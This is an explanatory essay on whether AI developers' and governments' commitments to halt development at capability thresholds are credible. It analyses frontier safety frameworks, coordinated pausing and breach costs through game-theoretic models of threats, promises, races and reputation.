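# Commitments to halt AI development at capability thresholds, and whether they can be believed

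## What is a commitment to halt, and when is it credible?

A commitment to halt AI development is a public statement, by a company or a government, that work on an AI system will stop or wait if the system reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. A common example is the ability to give real help with making a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable systems, have published such commitments since 2023, usually within a longer policy on testing and safeguards called a frontier safety framework. Governments have discussed similar shared limits. A halt may be much harder to carry out than to announce, because by the time a system reaches the threshold, the company has a valuable model and competitors close behind. Bargaining and deterrence theorists have long studied whether statements that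 were easy to make, such as threats of war or strikes, can restrain anyone once they become hard to act on.

Under an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to work out the idea in 2023, describes an example in detail in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. Suppose a model can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from extracting the coaching. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights, the numbers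 that make up a trained model and are needed to run a copy. Until the developer can meet both conditions, it should neither release nor store the model.

The trigger here is an ability, which Karnofsky called a tripwire, and he defined it more precisely than company policies did at the time. The malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance means, for instance, more than 10 percent. He did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. Later that year, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024) listed six candidate triggers, including dramatically faster discovery of software vulnerabilities and the automation of AI research. Karnofsky was looking for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion.

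The example doesn't specify who judges whether the model has the ability. Under the company policies that Karnofsky surveyed, the developer runs the tests and interprets the results, with some provision for telling the board and bringing in outside auditors. The decisive experiment would have novices try to build and release the weapon with the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so whoever judges has to rely on easier tests.

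The response is harsher than it looks, because a developer that may not even store a model has to delete it after paying to train it. Karnofsky concluded that, in practice, the developer would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

The halt has no set end date and lasts until the two safeguards exist. In 2024, nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests without making it refuse nearly everything. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, allowed for an indefinite pause if the capability could lead to human extinction. But a developer could resume sooner by convincing itself that weaker safeguards are enough, because words like "reliably" are open to interpretation.

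METR also proposed an exception, which Karnofsky repeated. A developer may keep going if it believes that other companies' progress poses an unacceptable risk and it has exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe. The exception is reasonable, and it at least forces an awkward public admission. But it can apply when a developer has a close rival, which is also when the developer would most want a way out of its commitment.

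### Stopping training, internal use or release

The word "halt" can mean several things. A halt to release keeps a model from customers. A halt to internal use also keeps it from the company's own staff, and a halt to training stops the company from making the model, or its successor, more capable. METR tied the kind of halt to the safeguard that was missing. It said that a developer that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model, "including internally", and that one that cannot protect the weights should secure them as best it can and build no more models with similar abilities until its security improves. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, set one risk level at which release would stop and a higher one at which development would stop.

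A company that halts only the release of a model can keep training it and use it for research, including research on the next model. It could therefore honour the halt fully and still end up with a much more capable system than the one that triggered it. The company also still holds the weights, and a thief who took them could remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that because development and internal use can themselves endanger the public, developers should forecast what their models will be able to do, test them before widespread internal use at the latest, and avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle.

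Even a halt to training needs a definition. METR counted better tools, better prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower task) as forms of scaling, so a company that suspended only its large training runs would still be scaling if it continued any of these.

Company policies that include a commitment to halt are recent. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy's most notable part as a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to scale outpaced its safety procedures. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, set out what any such policy should contain, but added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind by the middle of 2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a common set of commitments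 at a summit in Seoul. According to AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to set thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds. The text does not make clear whether "deploy" includes use by a company's own staff. Governments committed to less at the same meeting. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, but this did not commit them to halting development when a threshold is reached.

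### Threats, promises and self-binding

A pledge to halt is mostly not a threat, though people often discuss it in the language of deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defined a threat as an assertion that one will respond to the other side's behaviour by doing something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. A union makes a threat when it says it will hold a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour. Schelling suggested the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to act anyway, such as calling the police on a trespasser.

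In the loosest sense, a promise is a commitment that the other side welcomes. Schelling thought it might be better to reserve the word for a commitment that the other side can enforce or release the maker from. Self-binding does not require another side. Schelling's example, taken from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, is a dieter who bets that he will keep to his diet so that he will not be free to follow his appetite later.

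A developer's pledge to halt takes effect when its own model reaches the threshold, and the developer itself loses by stopping. The pledge is therefore partly a promise to others that the company will restrain itself, and partly self-binding, which limits what the company's later managers can do when they have the model and the sales forecasts in front of them. The self-binding can have effects long before the company reaches any threshold. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams had to step up hiring to have a reasonable chance of getting the next level of safeguards ready in time. The promise to others looks weaker, at least on Schelling's stricter definition, because Anthropic said it was adopting its policy unilaterally, and a unilateral policy does not by itself give outsiders the power to enforce it.

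A government that tells a company to stop or face penalties is making a threat. The penalty depends on what the company does, and the government would often rather avoid the court case and the damage to a domestic industry. If it would gladly enforce the rule anyway, "warning" is the better word. Threats can serve deterrence or compellence, which the university lecture notes *Credible Commitments* distinguish by what the speaker is trying to achieve. An order not to begin a training run is deterrence, while an order to shut down a run already under way is compellence.

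Schelling also showed that a threat may work only when paired with a promise. In one of his games, the target receives 1 by defying the threat and 0 by complying, so the threat alone fails. If the threatener also promises to treat the target well for complying, complying is worth 4 and the target complies. Likewise, a company that expects regulators to punish it whether or not it stops has no reason to stop.

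The guest post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, raises another problem with punishing after the fact. It argues that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. The post calls for red lines, publicly declared limits on what AI systems may do or what people may do with them, and says developers should therefore have to prove in advance that their systems will stay within those limits. Schelling proposed a similar remedy for acts that are hard to punish directly, which was to penalise something visible that comes earlier, such as carrying a weapon instead of using it. For AI, this would mean penalising developers for training or releasing a model without the proof.

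### The test of credibility

The simplest decision tree for a commitment to halt has two steps. First, the developer announces that it will halt at a capability threshold. Later, when the threshold is reached, the developer either halts or continues. The announcement is credible only if halting will be the better choice for the developer at that point, given that the model is already built and given how far its rivals have advanced.

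Write H for what halting is worth to the developer at that point, C for what continuing is worth, and B for the breach cost, which is whatever the developer loses by going back on its word: reputation, staff, customers, fines. The developer halts if

H > C − B, which is the same as B > C − H.

The breach cost has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to the developer and halting is worth 4. With a breach cost of 3, continuing is still worth 7, so the developer continues. With a breach cost of 8, continuing is worth only 2, so the developer halts. In one of Schelling's games, which has the same structure, a player's commitment works only if the penalty for abandoning it is greater than 2. A smaller penalty does not change what the opponent does and only leaves the player worse off.

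In the inequality, C includes the developer's own view of the danger. If a company's leaders believe that continuing would probably end in disaster for themselves as well as everyone else, C may be lower than H, and the company would then halt even with no breach cost. Its announcement would resemble Schelling's warning, which truthfully states what the speaker would want to do anyway, and would be fully credible. The inequality has no term for the developer's sincerity on the day of the announcement. A developer can be sincere at the first step and still find, at the second, that it would be better off continuing.

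The tree also assumes that everyone can see when a model has reached the threshold. A developer that judges its own tests can also conclude, at the second step, that the model falls just short. If nobody else can check this, the developer avoids both the halt and the breach cost.

Outsiders cannot observe H or C directly, so they may misjudge a commitment, and even when they judge it correctly they may not act on it. Whether the actor would halt, whether others believe it would, and whether that belief changes what they do are separate questions, and their importance differs between threats and promises. Schelling pointed out that whoever makes a promise has to carry it out if it works, whereas whoever makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. A government whose threat convinces a company never has to punish anyone, so threats work mainly by being believed, and a good bluff may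 be enough. A developer's promise to halt protects the public mainly through the halt itself. If everyone believes the promise but the developer would in fact continue, it keeps training the dangerous model while reassured regulators turn to something else.

A believable pledge can also lead competitors to speed up. METR worried in 2023 that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could. A rival that is racing mainly because it fears the other company will get there first might ease off if it believes the pledge. But one that wants the lead for its own sake may speed up, because it now knows when its competitor plans to stop.

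## Why might a developer break a promise it meant to keep?

The best plan to announce today may no longer be the best one to follow later, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described it for governments. In one example, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. Once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the money, so a government that cares about its citizens builds the dams. People can foresee this, so they build the houses despite the announcement.

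Nobody in the example is weak or dishonest. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, thought this was the surprising part. Complaints about a government are easy to explain when it is greedy or its citizens want different things, but the problem arises even when all households are identical. Kydland and Prescott proposed holding policymakers to a fixed rule instead of letting them choose the best action each time.

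A developer may break a pledge to halt that it meant to keep if the benefits come before the sacrifice. Suppose that a believed pledge is worth 15 to a developer, in recruits who care about safety and in patience from regulators, and that the developer will lose a net 10 by halting later. Pledging and then halting is worth 5, which is better than making no pledge. But when the threshold arrives, the developer already has the 15 and would only lose 10 by halting, so it continues, even though it forecast everything correctly. If the recruits and regulators see this coming, they won't offer the 15, so the developer has a reason to want a pledge it can't break.

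### What halting costs and what it prevents

The net cost of 10 could come about as follows, with numbers that are only an illustration. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if the developer continues, r the chance if it halts while its rivals continue, and D the loss that the developer would suffer in a catastrophe. Let C now stand for the cost of halting, in lost revenue and lost position, and A for the breach cost. The developer halts if

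(p − r)D + A > C.

The term (p − r)D is the part of the danger that the developer can remove by stopping. Take D = 1000, p = 5 percent, C = 20 and A = 0. If the rivals also stop, r is zero, and halting removes an expected loss of 50 at a cost of 20, so the developer halts without anyone enforcing the promise. If the rivals continue and their work alone carries a risk of 4 percent, halting removes only one percentage point of risk, which is worth 10, so the developer continues. It would halt only if the breach cost were above 10.

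Now suppose that the developer made its promise years earlier, when it had few customers and expected a halt to cost it only 5. Because 10 exceeded 5, it sincerely intended to halt even if its rivals carried on. Since then its revenue has grown and C has risen to 20, so by the same reasoning it continues. Unlike the version with the recruits and regulators, this one involves a forecasting error. The error is probably easy to make, because a developer drafts its policy before it knows what the dangerous model will be worth.

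It is also possible for r to exceed p. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals may believe that halting would leave the field to them. If r is 6 percent, halting adds an expected loss of 10, and the developer will halt only if the breach cost exceeds 30. Anthropic made a similar competitive argument when it dropped its promise in 2026. Outsiders can't easily check such an argument, and most developers would like to think they are more careful than their rivals.

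D is the developer's own loss, which may be far smaller than society's. If D is 400 or less, the developer continues even if every rival has stopped, because 5 percent of 400 is only 20. Setting r to zero when everyone stops is also optimistic, since the dangerous models still exist. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a game-theoretic study of two competing AI companies, instead assumes that models that are ahead of safety research keep generating risk during a pause until the research catches up.

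### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Whether the rivals stop depends partly on what they expect the developer to do. Several models of this problem have countries as the players, though the same structure can hold for companies. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build AGI, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country either holds back, developing at an ordinary pace with precautions, or accelerates at the expense of precautions. One of them is certain to build AGI first. At equal speeds each has a 50 percent chance of being first, and a country that holds back while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. The first country receives F and the second receives a smaller amount,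 S. If either accelerated, both lose c because of the added danger.

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(F − S), and the kind of game depends on whether that exceeds c. Abraham and colleagues worked only with letters. For a concrete case, take F = 100, S = 20 and x = 25 percent, so that accelerating alone gains 20. If c is 10, the payoffs are these, with country 1's first in each cell:

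| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Country 1 gains by accelerating whatever country 2 does, since 70 beats 60 and 50 beats 30. Country 2 reasons in the same way, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, the payoffs become:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
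|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

If one country holds back, the other now does best by holding back too, because it gets 60 instead of 50. If one accelerates, the other still does best by accelerating, because it gets 30 instead of 10. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are therefore both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or more loosely a coordination game.

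Neither country benefits from holding back alone in either table, and a larger c wouldn't change that. Both countries incur the whole of c if either one accelerates, so one can't reduce the danger by holding back while the other accelerates. In the halting inequality, this means r equals p. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

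In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which a state would pause even if its rival raced. Their model concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant tasks. The basic idea is that a missile mainly hurts the enemy, while losing control of superintelligence would also hurt the state that built it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains this idea for general readers. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

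In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and a state that wins while pausing has none. They compare how bad losing control would be with how good a safe win would be. Suppose two evenly matched states see the race as winner-takes-all and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. By the model's formulas, both race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds they are in an assurance game, where each should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races.

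A state with a clear lead, one that would win 88 percent of the time at equal effort, prefers to pause once the cost passes about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has paused. At costs between these two values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

The results on pausing alone deserve some suspicion, because a state that "pauses" in this model can still build superintelligence first. Against an evenly matched rival that is racing, it has about an 18 percent chance of doing so, and it then builds it safely. Pausing alone reduces the danger only because of that chance. A state or company that really stopped work would have no chance of building it first, so its rival's race would be as dangerous as before.

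In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies care only about profit. Each chooses its speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. When the leading company's capability gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and λ measures how dangerous racing is.

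- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, it no longer makes sense for both to race unconditionally.
- Between these values, racing and a shared safe pace are both stable, as in an assurance game.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where λ is 0.9 and the leader is deciding whether to slow down while its rival keeps racing. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing 0.3448, in units of its initial profit. The leader therefore races, but it gains less than 2 percent by doing so, and even a small breach cost could have changed its decision. They also find that restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and companies are more patient.

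Even without a penalty for breaking its promise, a developer has an interest in halting if it is in an assurance game and expects the others to halt too, or if its own halt would remove so much danger that it should stop whatever they do. In a prisoner's dilemma, it will keep a promise to halt only if breaking it carries a heavy penalty.

### Commitments with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when developers can make such promises to each other. Two developers race through about 100 rounds of work towards a large prize. In every round, each developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. The developers belong to a population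 of 100 and tend to copy whoever has been doing better, rather than calculate their best strategy.

Without commitments or sanctions, whether developers take precautions depends on how likely the disaster is. Below a probability of about 33 percent, they skip the precautions and are better off as a group for it. Above about 78 percent, they take them. Between these values, they skip the precautions even though they would be better off as a group if everyone took them.

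Han and colleagues then let the developers commit to safe conduct before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both sides agree to it, and a developer that declines can take risks without punishment. A developer that commits and then skips the precautions loses speed as a penalty. In one version, the other developer imposes the penalty and loses some speed too. In another, an outside institution imposes it. The population can include five types of developer: those that are always careful, those that refuse to commit and openly take risks, those that commit and break their word, those that keep their word but leave the punishing to others, and those that keep their word and punish cheats.

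In the middle range of risk, unsafe conduct was less common when developers could commit than under punishment alone, for most of the penalties Han and colleagues tried. Developers who punish cheats came to dominate the lower part of that range. At low risk, developers who openly took risks came to dominate, which Han and colleagues count as a success because blanket punishment would have suppressed useful innovation. But the penalty has to hurt the cheat much more than the punisher. When punishing slowed both equally, some cheats survived. Weaker penalties from an institution also reduced unsafe conduct less in the middle range.

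This is weak support for the pledges AI companies have actually made. A company with a unilateral policy has no partner ready to punish it. Han and colleagues also assume that a partner can see when the other side has skipped its precautions. In their model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so they can treat taking an almost one-in-three risk of disaster as good for the group. If a disaster also harmed the public, precautions would be worth taking at much lower levels of risk.

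### "I stop if you stop"

The developers who punish cheats in this model take precautions only when their partner has committed too. A company could write the same condition into its policy and promise to halt if its rivals halt. With the numbers used earlier, it would then have to halt only when r is zero, where halting prevents an expected loss of 50 and costs 20. It would no longer have to halt in the case where it would have broken its promise, because halting there prevented an expected loss of only 10 and still cost 20. In an assurance game, a conditional promise is therefore credible even with no breach cost. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that can count on the other to hold back still gets 70 by accelerating and only 60 by holding back, so its conditional promise is credible only if the breach cost exceeds 10.

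The threat of a renewed race can take the place of a penalty. Under what game theorists call a grim trigger, both sides hold back until one breaks the agreement, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that two companies can sustain a safe pace this way exactly when each prefers permanent restraint to permanent racing, provided the danger isn't so great that the threat to race would not be credible.

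The threat works less well near the end of the race. Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated game in which AGI may arrive in any round, after which no one can be punished. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma from the first table also has a small return in each round before AGI arrives: 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both accelerate, and 4 against 1 if only one accelerates. The grim trigger then works as long as AGI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving in the coming round. Above that, a country gains more from accelerating once than it loses from the race that follows. This is a problem for commitments tied to capability thresholds, because developers would reach the highest thresholds late in the race.

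Each side must also notice when the other has stopped holding back. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that build models internally and deploy them after a delay, where rivals can see only the deployed models. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies keep holding back only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone responds. A developer that suspects it is behind may also become less careful, an effect that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports in a simplified race.

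### Coordinated pausing

Two developers who each promise to stop if the other stops can both keep their promises by never stopping, so something has to set off the halt. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a failed test should do it. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
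3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model and investigates why it failed, and safeguards go in.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

The pause also covers access to similar models that are already on the market. Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a capability has to be or which models count as similar, so much of the scheme's force depends on who decides these questions. They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who decides.

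| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
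| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator, with fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other options to voluntary pausing. They think the mutual auditor best balances what would be good for society with what developers might accept, and that the law should eventually require pausing. They doubt that developers would sign a binding contract. Even if developers did, a court might not be able to force a company to pause, and the company could choose to pay the penalty and carry on. The penalty is the breach cost here, and Alaga and Schuett suggest tying it to revenue so that it grows with the temptation to carry on.

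A shared trigger also creates new ways to cheat. A developer behind its competitors might try to set off a pause to catch up, and one ahead might do the same to hold them back. Alaga and Schuett propose making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers, which should help, though an outsider still couldn't tell from either measure whether a borderline result was honest.

Antitrust law is a more basic obstacle. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Competitors who agree to stop developing their products could violate both. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest that each developer make its commitment independently, without discussing it with the others, and that an auditor or regulator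 pass on news of a failed test. In the US, they say, the scheme should not restrict prices or output in ways that let developers profit, and developers should not retaliate against companies that stay out. They warn that American courts may not accept the public benefit of a pause as a defence. They think an exemption may be worth exploring, since other industries have received them for matters of public importance.

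Some of these precautions undermine the scheme. In an assurance game, developers need to know that the others will stop, and they can't assure each other if they aren't allowed to discuss it. A ban on retaliation could also rule out some of the peer punishment that Han and colleagues' results depend on. An auditor with a separate contract with each company might solve part of the problem by telling each one that the others had signed, which is a stronger argument for a mutual auditor than convenience.

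### A condition that never comes true

A sceptic will object that the promise "I stop if everyone stops" is easy to make, because someone will always carry on. Even if each of ten rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all ten stop is only about 35 percent. With twenty rivals it is about 12 percent.

The objection is right about pledges with that wording, but a developer doesn't need every rival to stop. With D at 1000, p at 5 percent and C at 20, halting is in its interest whenever r is below 3 percent. Suppose that four rivals each contribute one percentage point to r. Once two of them have stopped, r is 2 percent and halting prevents an expected loss of 30, which is more than C, so the developer should stop even though the other two are still working. A pledge to halt once the most dangerous rivals, identified by name, had stopped, or once the risk from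 others fell to a stated level, would take effect in many cases where a pledge that required everyone to stop would not.

Unanimity does have the advantage of preventing free riding. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a country that can count on the other's restraint does best by accelerating, which gets it 70. If the other will hold back only when the first does, the first must choose between 60 for mutual restraint and 50 for a mutual race, so it holds back. But this works only if the conditional pledges are binding and each country can see what the other is doing.

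A developer that writes its own pledge to stop if its rivals stop may also decide whether they have done so, and it can nearly always point to some company that hasn't. The pledge would be much harder to escape if it named the rivals in advance and left an outsider, such as a mutual auditor, to judge whether they had stopped.

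## How can a costly threat or promise be made believable?

People can make a costly threat or promise believable by changing their own situation so that carrying it out becomes their better choice. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of a man who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to him. If he just says he won't pay more, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $19,000 would then cost him $24,000 in total, more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. If the seller can see the bet and the buyer can't cancel it, the seller does best to accept $16,000.

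The bet works because it sets a breach cost of $5,000, and the buyer could never gain more than $4,000 by going back on his word. He binds himself to get the better of the seller, but people also bind themselves to win trust, and Schelling noticed that they often lack the means. A kidnapper who has second thoughts would like to release his victim, and the victim would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Companies can bind themselves more easily because they can be sued. Schelling counted the right to be sued among their privileges, because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court.

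### Schelling's commitment devices

The simplest way to make a threat believable is to give up the option of backing down. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gave the example of an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that its enemy has to expect a fight instead of a retreat. The American garrison in West Berlin, about 7,000 soldiers, had a similar effect. It couldn't have stopped the Soviet army, but the soldiers' deaths would have left the United States no graceful way to stay out of the war. Promises can work like this too. Two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless. A developer's promise not to use a dangerous model is easier to believe once the developer has deleted the weights, though it could still train another.

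An actor can also delegate the decision to someone who will carry it out. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack even if the government gave no order, and to treat any order to stop as false. A threat can also be more believable because the delegate has different incentives. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. But a threat works only if the other side also believes that complying will spare it, and a delegate who can't be called off can weaken that belief. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that handing military decisions to AI agents could make threats more credible but undermine this reassurance if nobody can easily reverse what the agents do.

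Reputation is the most common way to make a threat or promise believable, and sometimes the only one available. Schelling thought the United States had to defend places of little value in themselves because the Soviet Union would otherwise stop believing American threats elsewhere. Each commitment was more believable because breaking it would weaken the others. He also thought a country could stake its reputation too often. If Congress passed a solemn resolution for every small piece of the world, the resolutions would soon lose their effect.

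A large commitment may be easier to believe when it is divided into small steps. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the whole million. If they take turns paying $10,000, neither risks more than $10,000 at a time, and each has a reason to continue because cheating would end the arrangement. Similarly, a donor country's threat to cut aid slightly after each small misuse of funds is more believable to the recipient than a threat to end all aid.

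Schelling advised against threatening to impose the whole punishment at one critical point, because the point is hard to define and the punishment would hurt both sides so much that nobody expects it to be carried out. A capability threshold that triggers a complete halt has both problems. A developer could instead commit to a short delay after each early warning sign. Outsiders would then see whether it accepts small losses before they have to rely on it to accept a large one.

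Small steps can also defeat a commitment. Schelling compared this to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child puts his feet in, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems worth an argument. Similarly, a model that improves through many minor updates could pass a threshold without any one update seeming to justify a halt.

The last device is for threats too terrible to carry out deliberately. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 from all-out war and 60 from backing down. Nobody will believe it would choose war. But it could believably take a step that carries a one-in-twenty chance of war, because the expected loss is only 50. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. The risk has to come from something outside the country's control, such as accidents and misread signals during a crisis, because otherwise the country would step in at the last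 moment to prevent the war.

Making a promise to halt probabilistic does little good, because a one-in-twenty chance of halting would leave the public unprotected nineteen times out of twenty.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, by creating a penalty they suffer only if they back down, or sink costs, by taking on an expense immediately, for instance by mobilising troops.

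Suppose a rival may seize a piece of territory. The leader would lose 30 by fighting for it and 20 by conceding it. The leader would therefore concede, so the rival ignores any threat to fight. Now suppose the leader publicly announces that the country will fight, and voters would punish backing down with a further loss of 15, called an audience cost. The leader would now lose 35 by conceding and still lose 30 by fighting, so the threat is credible. If the rival understands this and wants to avoid a war, it leaves the territory alone and the leader loses nothing.

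An audience cost of 5 would be too small to change the leader's choice. The leader would still concede, but would lose 25 instead of 20.

Suppose the leader instead spends 15 on mobilisation. That money is gone either way, so the leader now loses 45 in total by fighting and 35 by conceding, and still prefers to concede. If the rival already knows how much the leader cares about the territory, the spending achieves nothing.

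Mobilising troops can help make a threat believable when the rival doesn't know whether the leader would fight. Suppose any leader would lose 30 by fighting, while some would lose 20 by conceding and others 40, so that only the second kind would fight. Suppose also that a leader loses 25 by mobilising, and that this would scare the rival off. Mobilising is then worthwhile for leaders who would otherwise fight and lose 30, but not for those who would otherwise concede and lose 20. A rival that sees the troops mobilise can therefore conclude that this leader would fight. If leaders lost only 15 by mobilising, both kinds would do it and the rival would learn nothing.

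Many real actions both tie hands and sink costs. Slantchev argues that military moves do, and that scholars who looked only at the money wrongly dismissed mobilisation as a signal. Something similar may be true of AI developers' spending. A company that spends heavily on safety staff before it reaches a threshold shows that it takes the danger seriously, but it can't recover that money whether or not it later halts. The spending makes a halt more likely only if it also changes the later choice, for example by getting safeguards ready sooner, which would shorten the halt.

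Audience costs are attractive because a leader loses little by making an announcement that works. But they depend on how the audience reacts if the leader breaks the commitment. According to the theory, democratic leaders can send more convincing signals because they face open political competition, in which opponents can use a broken promise against them. But voters may be relieved if breaking the promise avoids a war. If the rival expects voters to forgive the leader, even a solemn announcement carries an audience cost close to zero from the day it is made. Political scientists have tested the theory in experiments and historical cases.

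### Reputation and the chain-store paradox

An actor with a long future already seems to have a reason to keep its promises, because breaking one will make people doubt the next. Selten (1978) showed in *The chain store paradox* that this argument can fail when everyone knows how many more times the situation will arise.

In his game, a chain has stores in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local business decides whether to open a competing store. If it stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, in which case each earns 2, or start a price war, in which case each earns 0. A price war costs the chain 2 in that town, but it might scare off the businesses in later towns. If the chain fought the first three entrants and the other 17 businesses stayed out, it would earn 85, compared with 40 from sharing the market in all 20 towns.

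In the last town, the chain has no later businesses to deter, so if the business enters, the chain will share the market. The business knows this and enters. In the nineteenth town, the chain can't affect what will happen in the twentieth, so a price war would again cost it 2 and gain it nothing, and the business there enters too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier town. The chain never fights, and all 20 businesses enter.

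Selten accepted the logic but found deterrence more plausible as behaviour, and he called the disagreement a paradox. He had himself introduced the concept of subgame perfection in 1965 to eliminate unreasonable equilibria, such as those that rest on threats nobody would carry out, according to Econlib, an online economics library. In a 1974 working paper, he proposed that people's limited rationality explains the gap between the theory and how they act. Rosenthal, in an early reply, thought that players should instead assign probabilities to each other's later moves, as they would in any decision under uncertainty. A business that thinks a price war more likely than not should then stay out of the market.

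Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the players rational but had the businesses believe there is a small chance that the chain is committed to fighting every entrant, whatever it costs. An ordinary chain can exploit this doubt by fighting early entrants, because a price war makes businesses in later towns think it more likely that the chain is committed.

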